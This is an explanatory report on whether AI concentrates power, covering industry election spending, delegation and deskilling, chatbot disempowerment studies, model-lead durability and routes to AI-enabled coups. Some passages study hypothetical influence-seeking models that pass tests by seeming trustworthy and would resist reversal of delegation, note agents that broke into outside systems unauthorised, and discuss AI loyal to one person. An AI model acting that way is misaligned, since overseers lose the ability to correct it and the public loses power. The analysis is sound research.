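These figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which was published before two of Leading the Future's races were decided. The success rates are weak evidence of what the money achieved, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, who would have won without its support.

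The New York primary that Mukunda discussed is more informative, because AI money was on both sides. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written a state AI law. Bores lost, although Public First spent $15 million supporting him. He thought the spending drew attention to AI as an issue.

After that race, Leading the Future became more cautious. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) connects the change to a backlash from both parties' voters. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites his figures, which show that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, but only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested races in the general election. In late October, Leading the Future still had about $34 million.

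Brockman also cancelled a planned second donation of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected. The staff, whose ability to leave had protected OpenAI's leaders from the board in 2023, had now restrained one of those leaders. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida but came out in favour of the kind of state AI rules that the group's donors oppose.

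By election day, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to an NBC exit poll. All this suggests that the industry's money bought influence but not power, although blocking laws takes fewer votes than passing them. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can block one. If a bill with broad support failed because a few senators feared the industry's money, that would be much stronger evidence of power than anything in the 2026 results.

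### "Almost by accident"

In February 2026, Amodei told the podcaster Nikhil Kamath that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power was concentrating in AI. He said it had happened "almost overnight, almost by accident", and that there was "a certain randomness" in who ended up running AI companies. Gupta reported the remarks in Mint.

Amodei knows the industry from the inside, and he doesn't obviously benefit from attributing his own position partly to luck. But he wants more regulation, and alarm about concentrated power helps him argue for it. He is probably right about how the companies rose. When researchers founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, few people expected it to become one of the most valuable companies in the world, or a group who left it to build another.

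What happened once they were there was much less accidental. The OpenAI employees who signed the letter in 2023 acted deliberately, as did the lawyers who removed the caps on the company's investors' profits. Brockman and Amodei each chose to put money into elections. Anthropic rewrote its promise to pause in the same month Amodei spoke to Kamath.

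## How do AI systems gain influence through delegation?

An AI system can gain influence without anyone planning it, because people keep giving it more to decide. Suppose a city employs ten inspectors to judge which reports of unsafe buildings are urgent. It buys software that ranks the reports, and at first an inspector checks every ranking. The inspectors agree with the software 19 times out of 20, so the city lets it handle routine reports alone. When inspectors retire, the city doesn't replace them. Five years later, three are left, and none has ranked a routine report in years. If the software starts making mistakes, or its supplier doubles the price, the city will have to recruit and train seven people while reports pile up.

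The software now affects far more of what happens in the city, although nobody has changed its code. It did the job well, so people gave it more to decide. They then lost practice at doing the job themselves, and taking it back became expensive. By Lazar's rule of thumb, the supplier probably holds the power over the city, since it can alter or withdraw the software.

Delegation can also happen without anybody announcing it. If an inspector has to approve each ranking but always says yes, the software is making the decisions in practice. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) makes this point about governments, calling deference "delegation by another name". In 2026 some AI agents took actions that nobody had authorised, such as breaking into outside computer systems, but this is a different problem because nobody had granted them that influence.

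### Doing well and getting more to do

Some of the best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can analyze the video and mark anything suspicious. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* describes a Danish trial with 795 patients. With the software, doctors found at least one adenoma in 59.1% of patients, compared with 46.6% without it.

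The improvement was clear among doctors who had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, but not among the rest. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports the reverse from a trial of the same product in Norway. With the software, inexperienced doctors found growths of at least 5 millimetres in 39.5% of patients, up from 31.9%, while experienced doctors did no better. The software probably helps some doctors, but the two trials found the benefit in opposite groups. If a hospital gives it to every doctor, some may rely on it without benefiting.

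In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that, as of August, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise the work.

Anthropic produced these figures itself and used its own models as raters, so the ratings may be too favorable to Claude. The direction is believable, because Anthropic had already said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May. But leading a task is different from choosing which tasks are worth doing. The figures also don't show whether Anthropic's researchers have become less able to do the work themselves, or whether Claude's help is widening the company's lead.

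### Losing practice

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how well 19 experienced Polish doctors at four centres performed colonoscopies without AI in the three months before their centres introduced it and the three months after. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other study with direct evidence that medical AI erodes skill. The table shows the results beside those of Pedersen and colleagues, who followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after their use of AI software.

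| Doctors | What they found | Before AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 experienced, Poland | At least one adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| 6 experienced, Norway | At least one growth of 5 mm or more | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced, Norway | At least one growth of 5 mm or more | 31.9% | 36.3% |

If the fall in adenoma detection at the Polish clinics reflects lost skill, a clinic that switched off its software would, at least for a while, find adenomas in about six fewer patients out of every 100 than it did before buying the software. But Budzyń and colleagues didn't assign patients at random. The clinics may have used the software on the patients most likely to have adenomas, which would leave fewer to find in everyone else.

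Pedersen and colleagues found no significant loss of skill in either group. They point out that the Polish doctors were still using the software on other patients during the second period, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Doctors' skill may therefore dip while they have access to AI and recover once they have to work without it. If so, delegation would be much easier to reverse.

However, the Norwegian trial can't rule out a lasting loss. Its margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The inexperienced doctors were still learning during the 17 months or so that, on average, separated their first and last phases, so ordinary improvement could have hidden some loss.

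Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, models the same process for whole institutions. He uses C for people's capacity to question and change an AI system's decisions. Each year it changes according to

next C = C × (1 − δD − α),

where D is the share of decisions that people have delegated and δ is the yearly loss from delegating everything. The number α is a further loss that applies only when people leave their capacity unused. Sahoo sets δ at 0.08 and α at 0.09. An institution that delegates everything and never practises then keeps 83% of its capacity after one year and about 16% after ten. He concludes that institutions would pass a point of no return after 15 to 20 years.

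This equation has no term for training or hiring, so capacity can only fall. Sahoo has therefore assumed the permanent decline that his model appears to predict. In real institutions, whether the loss is permanent depends mostly on whether they rebuild capacity through training or hiring.

### What people hand over to a chatbot

Doctors and officials delegate as part of their jobs, while *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined what people delegate in private. The researchers, two of whom work at Anthropic, used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values.

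Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information, occurred in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe cases of any kind occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development.

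Some users asked Claude for complete romantic messages and instructions on when to send them, then apparently sent the messages word for word. A few later said they regretted it. But users gave a thumbs-up to the moderate and severe cases more often than to the average conversation. These cases also became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, although this could be because different people were sending feedback.

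The AI classifier came within one level of a human rater's score more than 95% of the time. But the scale has only four levels, so the classifier could still have rated many mild cases as moderate. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't see whether anyone delegated more decisions over time. They stress that deferring to somebody isn't harmful in itself, since people reasonably defer to their doctors.

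### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

People may discover how much they rely on a system only when they lose it. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some said they had lost a friend. Within about a day Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT again in February 2026, saying only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Users protested again, but OpenAI didn't bring it back.

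GPT-4o stayed available for another six months because users feared losing it, although the model had done nothing to bring this about. It is hard to tell how many people felt this way. Those who complained may not have been typical, but the 0.1% share of users who chose GPT-4o probably understates the attachment, because free users couldn't choose it.

People can miss a model without having let it make decisions for them. Some users liked the model's warmth, and others had built their working routines around it. OpenAI kept the power throughout, because it could retire the model whenever it was willing to accept the complaints.

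### Training that favours influence-seekers

A developer that trains its models on users' approval may unintentionally encourage reliance. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that scores possible responses during training. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses, but it sometimes gave a higher score to the response with more potential to disempower the user.

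In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that training might produce systems that seek influence for themselves. Training adjusts a model repeatedly and keeps the changes that improve its score. A model that understood the world well and had the goal of gaining influence would try to score highly, because developers release and trust high-scoring models. A model whose only goal was to do its job would also try to score highly, so developers couldn't tell the two apart by their scores.

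Suppose that 1 in 1,000 candidate models seeks influence, and that a developer keeps only the models that pass all of its ten tests. The influence-seekers pass every test. The others sometimes misunderstand what the developer wants, so they pass each test only half the time. Influence-seekers then make up about half of the remaining models. If the others also passed every test, the share would stay at 1 in 1,000. The danger therefore depends on whether influence-seekers do better on the developer's tests than models that are sincerely trying to help. Real training changes one model gradually, so this example illustrates only the logic of selection.

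Christiano worried that many different goals could lead a model to seek influence, while only a narrow range of goals would match what its developer intended. He found some reassurance in the small steps by which training works, because a model might learn to do roughly the right thing before it is capable enough to benefit from seeking influence. He didn't know how often influence-seeking models would appear, but he thought it "very plausible" that they would by default.

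Influence-seekers would be hard to remove, because developers who give more responsibility to models that seem trustworthy also favour models that are good at seeming trustworthy. Christiano expected influence-seekers to begin by being useful, for example by giving sensible policy advice so that more people would consult them. At that stage they would look like the city's ranking software. The difference might become visible only in a crisis where so many automated systems failed together that people couldn't recover and the influence-seekers no longer gained anything by being helpful.

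Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives a reason to doubt that training would produce such patient models. A model that behaves well only to serve a distant goal has to keep checking that good behaviour still serves that goal. If the check never changes what the model does during training, the model may gradually lose that reasoning and come to pursue whatever training rewards. It might then cheat on a test, but it would have less reason to build up influence for later.

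### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of society even if no AI system ever sought influence. It argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well now because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't run without people. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, so companies have to employ people and sell them things they want.

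The argument begins with AI becoming a better or cheaper substitute for people in almost every role. Companies that insist on human decisions then lose business to those that don't. People also stop learning skills that they expect AI to take over, so human ability starts to decline before AI can do the work. As wages shrink, consumers have less to spend, strikes lose their force, and governments need their citizens' labour less. More and more economic activity serves purposes that nobody chose.

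Something similar could happen to culture. The spread of harmful ideas has been limited because a movement that ruined its followers eventually ran out of them. AI systems could keep spreading an idea even if it ruined the people who believed it. An early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, which became part of the training data for later models. Other companies' models have since adopted the same persona after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because AI models reproduce it easily.

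Kulveit and colleagues argue that government intervention in the economy, such as taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, would only move the problem from the economy to politics. People living on these payments would depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes. AI companies could also use their growing wealth to influence the government trying to restrain them. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

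The claim that competition drives out human control holds in some markets but not others. Suppose a company has to spend £2 to check the AI decisions behind every £100 of sales, and checking prevents mistakes that would cost £3. If the company pays for its own mistakes, it makes more money by checking. If its customers bear £2 of the £3, checking saves the company only £1, so it makes more money by not checking, and rivals that keep checking fall behind. Competition therefore erodes human control mainly where companies can make others pay for the companies' mistakes. Governments can change this by making companies liable.

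The argument also depends on AI replacing people almost everywhere. Even then, if the owners of AI companies still decide what the machines do, the owners are more likely to gain power. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this could happen, but they think AI may work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to supervise. Existing evidence can't settle this prediction about future systems. Two of Kulveit's colleagues, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on the study of Claude conversations, which looks for early signs of a related problem in individuals.

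### Trusting what nobody can check

Sahoo argues that people are likely to be least careful with AI where they can't check its answers. Officials delegate partly because a system with a stated objective seems more neutral than a colleague with opinions. If the subject is too complex for anyone to check the system's answers, nobody catches its mistakes, and it keeps its reputation for objectivity. Sahoo calls this the *legitimacy paradox*, because the system seems most legitimate where human oversight is weakest.

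*The Chancellor Trap* (2026) compares such a system to a chancellor who controls what the ruler sees, even though the ruler still signs every decision. The system's authority comes from a promise of efficiency, whereas a human chancellor's might come from tradition or a constitution.

Sahoo gives no evidence that people react this way. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) claims, by contrast, that even correct decisions look arbitrary when nobody can give understandable reasons for them. Each claim could be true of different people. An official who sees good overall results may trust the system, while someone whose benefits it has stopped will want to know why.

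The conversations with Claude fit Sahoo's idea to some extent. Users often asked what another person was thinking or feeling, which neither they nor Claude could check, and conversations about relationships had the highest rate of potential disempowerment. The rate was very low in software development, where bad code often fails as soon as somebody runs it. But relationships also involve people's values much more than code does, which alone could explain the difference.

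Institutions may also refuse to delegate what they can't check. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) proposes, as a hypothesis for researchers to test, that a financial institution will stop giving an AI agent more freedom once it can no longer verify what the agent does, and will stop sooner when more is at stake. For example, a bank might let an agent sort alerts about possible money laundering but require a person to approve closing one. The hypothesis is plausible for banks because they answer to regulators, but requiring approval adds no protection if the person always approves.

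Appeals can have the same weakness. Sahoo warns that an appeals process may reassure people enough to accept further delegation, even if appeals almost never succeed. A low success rate alone doesn't show that the process is flawed, because appeals also fail when the original decisions were right. A better test is to have independent reviewers decide a sample of cases again without seeing the system's answers.

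### Taking tasks back

People often take tasks back when a system fails. In 2020 England cancelled its A-level exams because of the pandemic and used a statistical formula to set the grades. The formula lowered about 39% of the grades teachers had proposed. Students protested, and the government dropped the formula four days after the results came out. The payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents, but in 2025 it started recruiting people again after finding that quality had suffered.

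These reversals show that delegation can be undone. Opacity can make a reversal more likely because, as Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues point out, a state can't defend a decision through normal administrative or legal channels if nobody can explain it. But reversal was much easier in both cases than it would be for the city that let its inspectors go. The students could see at once that they had lost out, and the government already had the teachers' grades. Klarna could hire from a large pool of people who knew how to do the job.

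An organisation can also move a task from one AI system to another, as the Department of War did when it replaced Claude with rival models. Such a switch weakens the old supplier's influence but leaves much of the work with AI.

Christiano worries mainly about a later stage, when people have handed most of the work to AI systems. He said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that people would then have no other way to get things done, and that the AI systems doing almost everything wouldn't want them to reverse the change. In 2019, he had suggested that if people are good at fixing small failures, they may never have the medium-sized failure that would prompt a bigger response. A long record of reversing small handovers is therefore weak evidence that people could reverse a large one.

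Organisations can make delegation easier to reverse by continuing to practise the work themselves. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration found that pilots were making more errors when they flew by hand, and urged airlines to let them do so more often. The city could likewise have its three remaining inspectors rank one routine report in ten without seeing the software's answer. This would take some of their time, but the city would learn how good the software is and whether its inspectors could still do the job.

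## Do leads in AI last?

An organisation that has handed work to one company's AI can switch more easily if another company soon sells something as good. The Department of War could replace Claude within months because it had three other suppliers. How secure a leading developer's position is therefore depends partly on how long its lead lasts. Leads in model quality have mostly been short, while leads in making AI chips have lasted for years.

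### Who has had the best model

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines the results of more than 50 tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It needs many tests because each one is informative only over a limited range. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to the results of each test, of the form

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(c − d))),

where c is the model's capability, d is the test's difficulty, and a is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose a is 0.2. On a test with a difficulty of 150, a model with a capability of 150 can expect to score 50%, and a model with a capability of 160 can expect 88%. On a test with a difficulty of 120, both would score above 99%, so the test couldn't tell them apart. Epoch estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together. The scale itself is arbitrary, and Epoch chose to put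 Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

OpenAI's GPT-4 had the top score for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. Between then and June 2026, 17 models took the lead, starting with Claude 3 Opus, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* interprets this as a sign that competition has become much fiercer.

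That is only partly right, because OpenAI often replaced its own model at the top, as it did with GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5 in October 2025. This table adds up the days each company held the top spot between 29 February 2024, when GPT-4 lost it, and 9 June 2026, based on the release dates in Epoch AI's list of record-setting models.

| Company | Days with the top score | Share of the period | Longest unbroken run |
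|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 668 | 80% | 216 days |
| Anthropic | 124 | 15% | 84 days |
| Google | 39 | 5% | 23 days |

The lead changed companies only nine times in those years, counting the changes on the first and last days. Globaia, which charts the same index, later counted 12. Individual models lose the lead quickly, but one company has usually held it.

OpenAI's 80% overstates its advantage, because Epoch counts any increase as a new record, even one well within the margin of error. In one edition of the index, GPT-5.5 Pro led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by 0.3 points in June 2026, but in a later edition Claude Fable 5 led by 0.8 points. Each score has a margin of error of about three points, so nobody can say with confidence which model was better.

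The index also doesn't measure some things that matter to customers, such as price and speed. A model that excels at one specialised job may get a low score, and developers can tune their models to do well on particular tests. Most unreleased models don't appear in the index.

### How far behind the others are

Customers don't always need the best model, and some companies release *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. A developer can't withdraw a model that its customers have already downloaded, so open models reduce the fear of losing access that can keep a leader in place.

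In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, up from three months in an analysis the previous October. The average gap was 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took more than eight months to go from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which makes four months look short.

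Release dates suggest that how far open models lag behind closed ones varies a good deal. GLM-5.2, the best open model in June 2026, had a score that closed models had passed seven months earlier. A month later the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which was a little over four months behind. The real lag may be longer, since Epoch has some evidence that developers of open models tune them to the tests more aggressively than developers of closed models do.

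Chinese models, both open and closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

The next table gives each company's best score in Epoch's data at the start of August 2026. The last column converts points into months at the recent pace of progress, about 14 points a year.

| Company | Best model | Score | Months behind the leader |
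|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | less than 1 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 5 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 | 7 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 154.4 | 7 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | 154.3 | 7 |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | 153.9 | 7 |

Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had ever set a record, but by August Google appeared to be behind two Chinese companies that had never set one. The three companies' margins of error overlap, so that order could be wrong, but Google had clearly fallen behind the leaders. A newcomer with enough money can also catch up quickly. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and in July 2025 its Grok 4 came within a point of the record. So far, companies have been able to join the group near the top and to drop out of it.

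### Customers and revenue

Customers have also changed suppliers, though the data on this are weaker. The investment firm Menlo Ventures (2025), in *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, estimated how businesses divided their spending on language models.

| Developer | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | 27% |
| Anthropic | 12% | 40% |
| Google | 7% | 21% |
| All three | 69% | 88% |

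Menlo Ventures owns part of Anthropic, so it has an interest in this result. Its estimates also leave out consumers, among whom ChatGPT was far ahead.

If the estimates are roughly right, the leader lost nearly half its share in two years, while the three companies together gained 19 percentage points. The lead can therefore change hands even as the market closes to other companies. A business that dislikes OpenAI's terms can go to Anthropic, but it has fewer alternatives if all three companies want the same terms. Counting how often the lead changes hands isn't enough to detect this concentration, because the count would be just as high if the same three companies took turns forever.

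Market shares can change this fast because the whole market is growing quickly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that AI developers' revenue roughly triples every year, with Anthropic a notable exception. A company with four times a rival's revenue will have only 1.2 times as much a year later if its own revenue triples while the rival's grows tenfold.

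Something like this seems to have happened in 2026. Reuters reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* that Anthropic had reached that annual rate by the end of July. In late September, Axios reported in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* that OpenAI was at a similar level. Both figures come from unnamed sources, they refer to different months, and the companies may count sales through cloud providers differently. The figures suggest that the two companies are now close, but don't show which is ahead.

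Investors still pay for most of what AI developers spend, so developers don't yet need high revenue to keep competing. One that falls behind for a few months can survive if its investors expect it to recover. The difficulty of switching between AI agents could make customers stay with one developer longer than they have so far.

### Chips and computing capacity

Leads last much longer among the companies that supply the developers. The dominant suppliers in Stead and Hobbs's figures have all led for years. Nvidia has led in AI chips since researchers began training neural networks on graphics chips in the early 2010s, and TSMC took the lead in advanced chipmaking from Intel in the late 2010s. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have been the largest cloud companies for most of the past decade.

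A rival chipmaker needs more than a few hundred new researchers to catch up. A factory for advanced chips costs tens of billions of dollars, takes years to build, and needs machines that only the Dutch firm ASML knows how to make. Nvidia also benefits from software it first released in 2007, which a generation of programmers has learned to use. These leads can still end. Intel made the world's most advanced chips for decades before it ran into trouble with a new manufacturing process and TSMC overtook it.

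Ownership of computing capacity could change faster than ownership of the factories. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold each year, so about 70% of it is less than a year old. A company that started with no chips and bought a fifth of one year's new supply would own 14% of the total by the end of that year. It would need enough money and electricity, and Nvidia would have to agree to sell it that many chips.

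A strong position in chips doesn't guarantee a lead in models. Google designs its own AI chips and owns a large share of the world's computing capacity, but its best model was about seven months behind in August 2026. Nvidia sells to nearly all the leading developers, so its dominance doesn't favour any one of them, though it gives Nvidia some influence over who can compete when chips are scarce.

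### From a temporary lead to a permanent one

Past leads may be a poor guide to future ones if AI begins to do most AI research. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could then produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. The world's research effort currently grows by less than 5% a year, because it depends on the number of human researchers. They estimate that the total thinking done by AI is growing more than 500 times faster than the total done by people. Once the two totals are about equal, AI's growth would largely determine how fast the overall research effort grows.

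In these conditions, MacAskill and Moorhouse think a country or company could turn a temporary advantage into permanent dominance. It might buy rare minerals or the best sites for power stations before others realised their value. It could build solar farms in places that nobody owns, such as the high seas or outer space, file patents on a huge scale, or use its influence to shape regulation in its favour. By the time rivals had the same technology, the leader would already hold what they needed to compete.

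A lead could also grow without any of these tactics. In a toy example, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine two economies that follow exactly the same path, with one a step ahead. If the size of an economy at time t is e^t, which is ordinary exponential growth, the leader is always about 2.7 times as big. If the size is e^(t²), so that growth itself keeps speeding up, the ratio becomes

e^((t+1)² − t²) = e^(2t+1).

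The leader is then 2.7 times as big as the follower at the start, 20 times at t = 1 and nearly 150 times at t = 2, although the follower is never more than one step behind. The same could happen with AI models. If some measure of capability doubles every four months, a developer with a four-month lead scores twice as high as its rival. If the measure came to double every month, the same lead would make its score 16 times as high.

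The example assumes the follower learns nothing from the leader. AI developers constantly learn from one another by reading papers, hiring each other's staff and studying each other's products, which is probably one reason the lags have stayed so short. Some of the tactics also depend on the government. A patent is worth something only if courts enforce it, and a state can tax or take back a power station. A company could avoid this only by controlling the state or becoming too strong for it.

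### Is the feedback strong enough?

The toy example also assumes that growth keeps speeding up. Cunningham and colleagues, most of them economists, examined whether AI research has reached the point where progress would accelerate by itself, without more human researchers or chips.

Their model follows a loop. Better algorithms let a developer train a more capable AI with the same chips, and the more capable AI helps find better algorithms. Working against this, new improvements get harder to find. Progress accelerates by itself if

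(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithms on capability) > 1.

Each term is an *elasticity*, the percentage change in one thing that results from a 1% change in another. The first term compares how fast algorithms improve with how fast research effort grows. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set this term at 1. They estimate from past models that tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points to a model's score on Epoch's index. The middle term then has to be at least 0.15, so one more point on the index must make AI research at least about 15% more productive.

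One estimate is that each point of improvement in AI models raises engineers' output by about 9%. In early 2025, AI had no clear effect on engineers' output. By the time Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive, its models had gained 16 points, which works out to about 9% per point, compounded. On these numbers, tripling the efficiency of algorithms would raise research effort by only about 85%, but research effort would have to triple to keep progress from slowing down.

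Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation. They think the engineers' fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also point out that research output tends to rise by less than the speed-up on people's own tasks, because human labour is only part of what research needs. But 9% is an average since early 2025, and they expect the figure to rise as models improve.

The conclusion also depends heavily on the first term. Cunningham and colleagues mention a newer estimate, by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, that algorithms improve tenfold each year if all kinds of improvement are counted. If that is right and research effort is still tripling, the threshold falls to about 7% and the loop would already be strong enough. If research effort had grown fivefold instead, the threshold would be about 11% and the loop would again be too weak. Effort may well have grown faster than they assume. OpenAI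 said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had risen 100-fold in six months. The finding is the best available estimate, but it is much too uncertain to rule out that the threshold is close.

This threshold also affects whether leads last. Below it, a company's algorithms improve more slowly the better they already are, so a rival with equal staff and chips gradually catches up. Above it, the company with better algorithms improves faster and pulls away. Fearon's model of two states dividing territory has the same kind of tipping point.

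Even then, a shortage of chips and the spread of improvements between developers could keep one company from pulling away. In 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing for experiments and other work outside its final training runs, so thousands of automated researchers might spend much of their time waiting for chips. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models several developers and finds that shared improvements can make acceleration self-sustaining across the whole field when it wouldn't be for any single developer. Progress would then be very fast, but the developers would advance more or less together.

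Progress might also come in a spurt that soon ends. AI is likely to be best at improving things that are easy to check, such as how efficiently a program uses a chip. If a program already runs at half the chip's maximum speed, its speed can at most double. A spurt could still be enough for MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument to hold, since a company far ahead for a year could buy land, file patents and lobby governments in that time.

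### Signs that leads are getting longer

If leads begin to lengthen, the time a company stays on top should increase before the time a single model does. OpenAI's 216 days in 2025 is the longest run since GPT-4, so a company that led for more than a year, by more than the margin of error, would clearly break the recent pattern. A growing lag for open models would be another sign, but the rise in that lag from three months to four is too small to mean much by itself.

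Each company's share of revenue and computing capacity would help show whether a lead in models was turning into a more durable advantage. If the company with the best model also got a rising share of new chips each year, its rivals would find it harder to catch up even if they had the same ideas.

The strength of the research loop is harder to observe, because the companies hold most of the evidence. Even the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads doesn't show how much Claude speeds it up. Cunningham and colleagues want developers to publish how quickly their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. The best test would be an experiment that gave some researchers a newer model than others and compared their progress. A cheaper test would be to ask research managers how much faster their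 work would go with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

Public data such as Epoch's index could also show a developer's lead shrinking while its real lead grows. This could happen if the developer kept its best model for its own research and sold only an older one. Outsiders would need access to its unreleased models to notice, and the developer would have a good commercial reason to refuse.

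## Would lasting influence give a few people control?

A developer that kept its best model for itself might be further ahead than outsiders realised, but it would still have to obey the courts, pay taxes and persuade people to work for it. It would hold concentrated power only if others could no longer effectively contest its decisions. Anyone who expects AI to lead to concentrated power has to explain how the people who can refuse or object today would lose that ability.

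### Three routes to control

80,000 Hours describes three routes by which a few people could gain control. One is to take over an existing institution, such as a government. This is hard in established democracies, which almost never have military coups and seldom become full dictatorships. AI could make it easier, because a small group with a large AI workforce would need help from far fewer people.

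A few people could also gain control by becoming so rich that existing institutions no longer matter much. About half of world output, or roughly $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour. If AI did most of this work and one company collected a tenth of that money, its revenue would be $5 trillion a year, more than seven times Walmart's.

In the extreme version, a country or company outgrows the rest of the world. A country that started with half of world output and grew by 30% a year while everyone else grew by 5% would have 99% after about 22 years. But no country has much more than a quarter today, and 80,000 Hours lists several other obstacles. The leader would have to give up some of the gains from trade and stop its technology from spreading. Its own factions might also follow its example and try to outgrow one another. Rivals would have two decades to respond, so a milder version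 seems more likely, in which a government gets most of its revenue from AI companies and pays more attention to them than to voters.

The remaining route is to impair the public's understanding of what is happening, which 80,000 Hours calls *epistemic interference*. Companies and governments might keep their AI work secret, or events might move too fast for anyone without the best AI to follow. AI advisers might favour the company that built them, even if nobody intended it. Lobbyists could use AI to design a separate campaign for every legislator. This is the least studied route, and 80,000 Hours doubts that it would lead to extreme concentration by itself.

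The three routes could reinforce one another. People who control a government can enrich themselves and restrict what others find out. Wealth buys political influence, and a confused public is slow to resist people gaining either. All of this already happens on a small scale. But gains in power can also provoke resistance, as the AI industry's election spending did in 2026. The process would keep accelerating only if each gain helped more than the resistance hurt, and nobody has measured whether it does.

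### Why rulers have needed people

The main reason to think AI could remove this resistance is that it could replace the people rulers have always needed. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) points out that even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse orders. AI that could do all their jobs and was loyal to one person would end that dependence, though Forethought stresses that it would have to be far more capable than today's AI.

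Large projects have needed a lot of people too. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs about 1.5 million. Governments also have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because healthy, contented people work more, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel.

The argument depends on five premises:

- Rulers treat people well, and share power with them, largely because they need them.
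- AI and robots will be able to do nearly all the work that rulers need.
- These systems will obey a few people, even when the orders are illegal or cruel.
- Institutions will hand the work over to them.
- Nobody who still has power will stop this in time.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* warns that evidence for one step in such a chain doesn't automatically support the whole chain. If each of the five premises has a 70% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is 17%. If each has a 90% chance, the chance that all five are true is 59%. These figures cover just one path, and a small group might still gain control in some other way if a premise is false.

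#### Does being needed protect people?

For most of history, rulers needed peasants to grow food and still treated them badly. One explanation for the change is that firearms made large armies of ordinary men useful, so rulers had to offer those men something in return. If so, how well ordinary people are treated depends more on whether rulers need them as soldiers than on whether rulers need their labor.

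People can also have leverage without being economically useful. Pensioners do little paid work and no fighting, but many democracies pay them generously because they vote. Norway's government gets a large share of its income from oil, yet it serves its citizens, probably in part because Norway was a democracy before it found oil.

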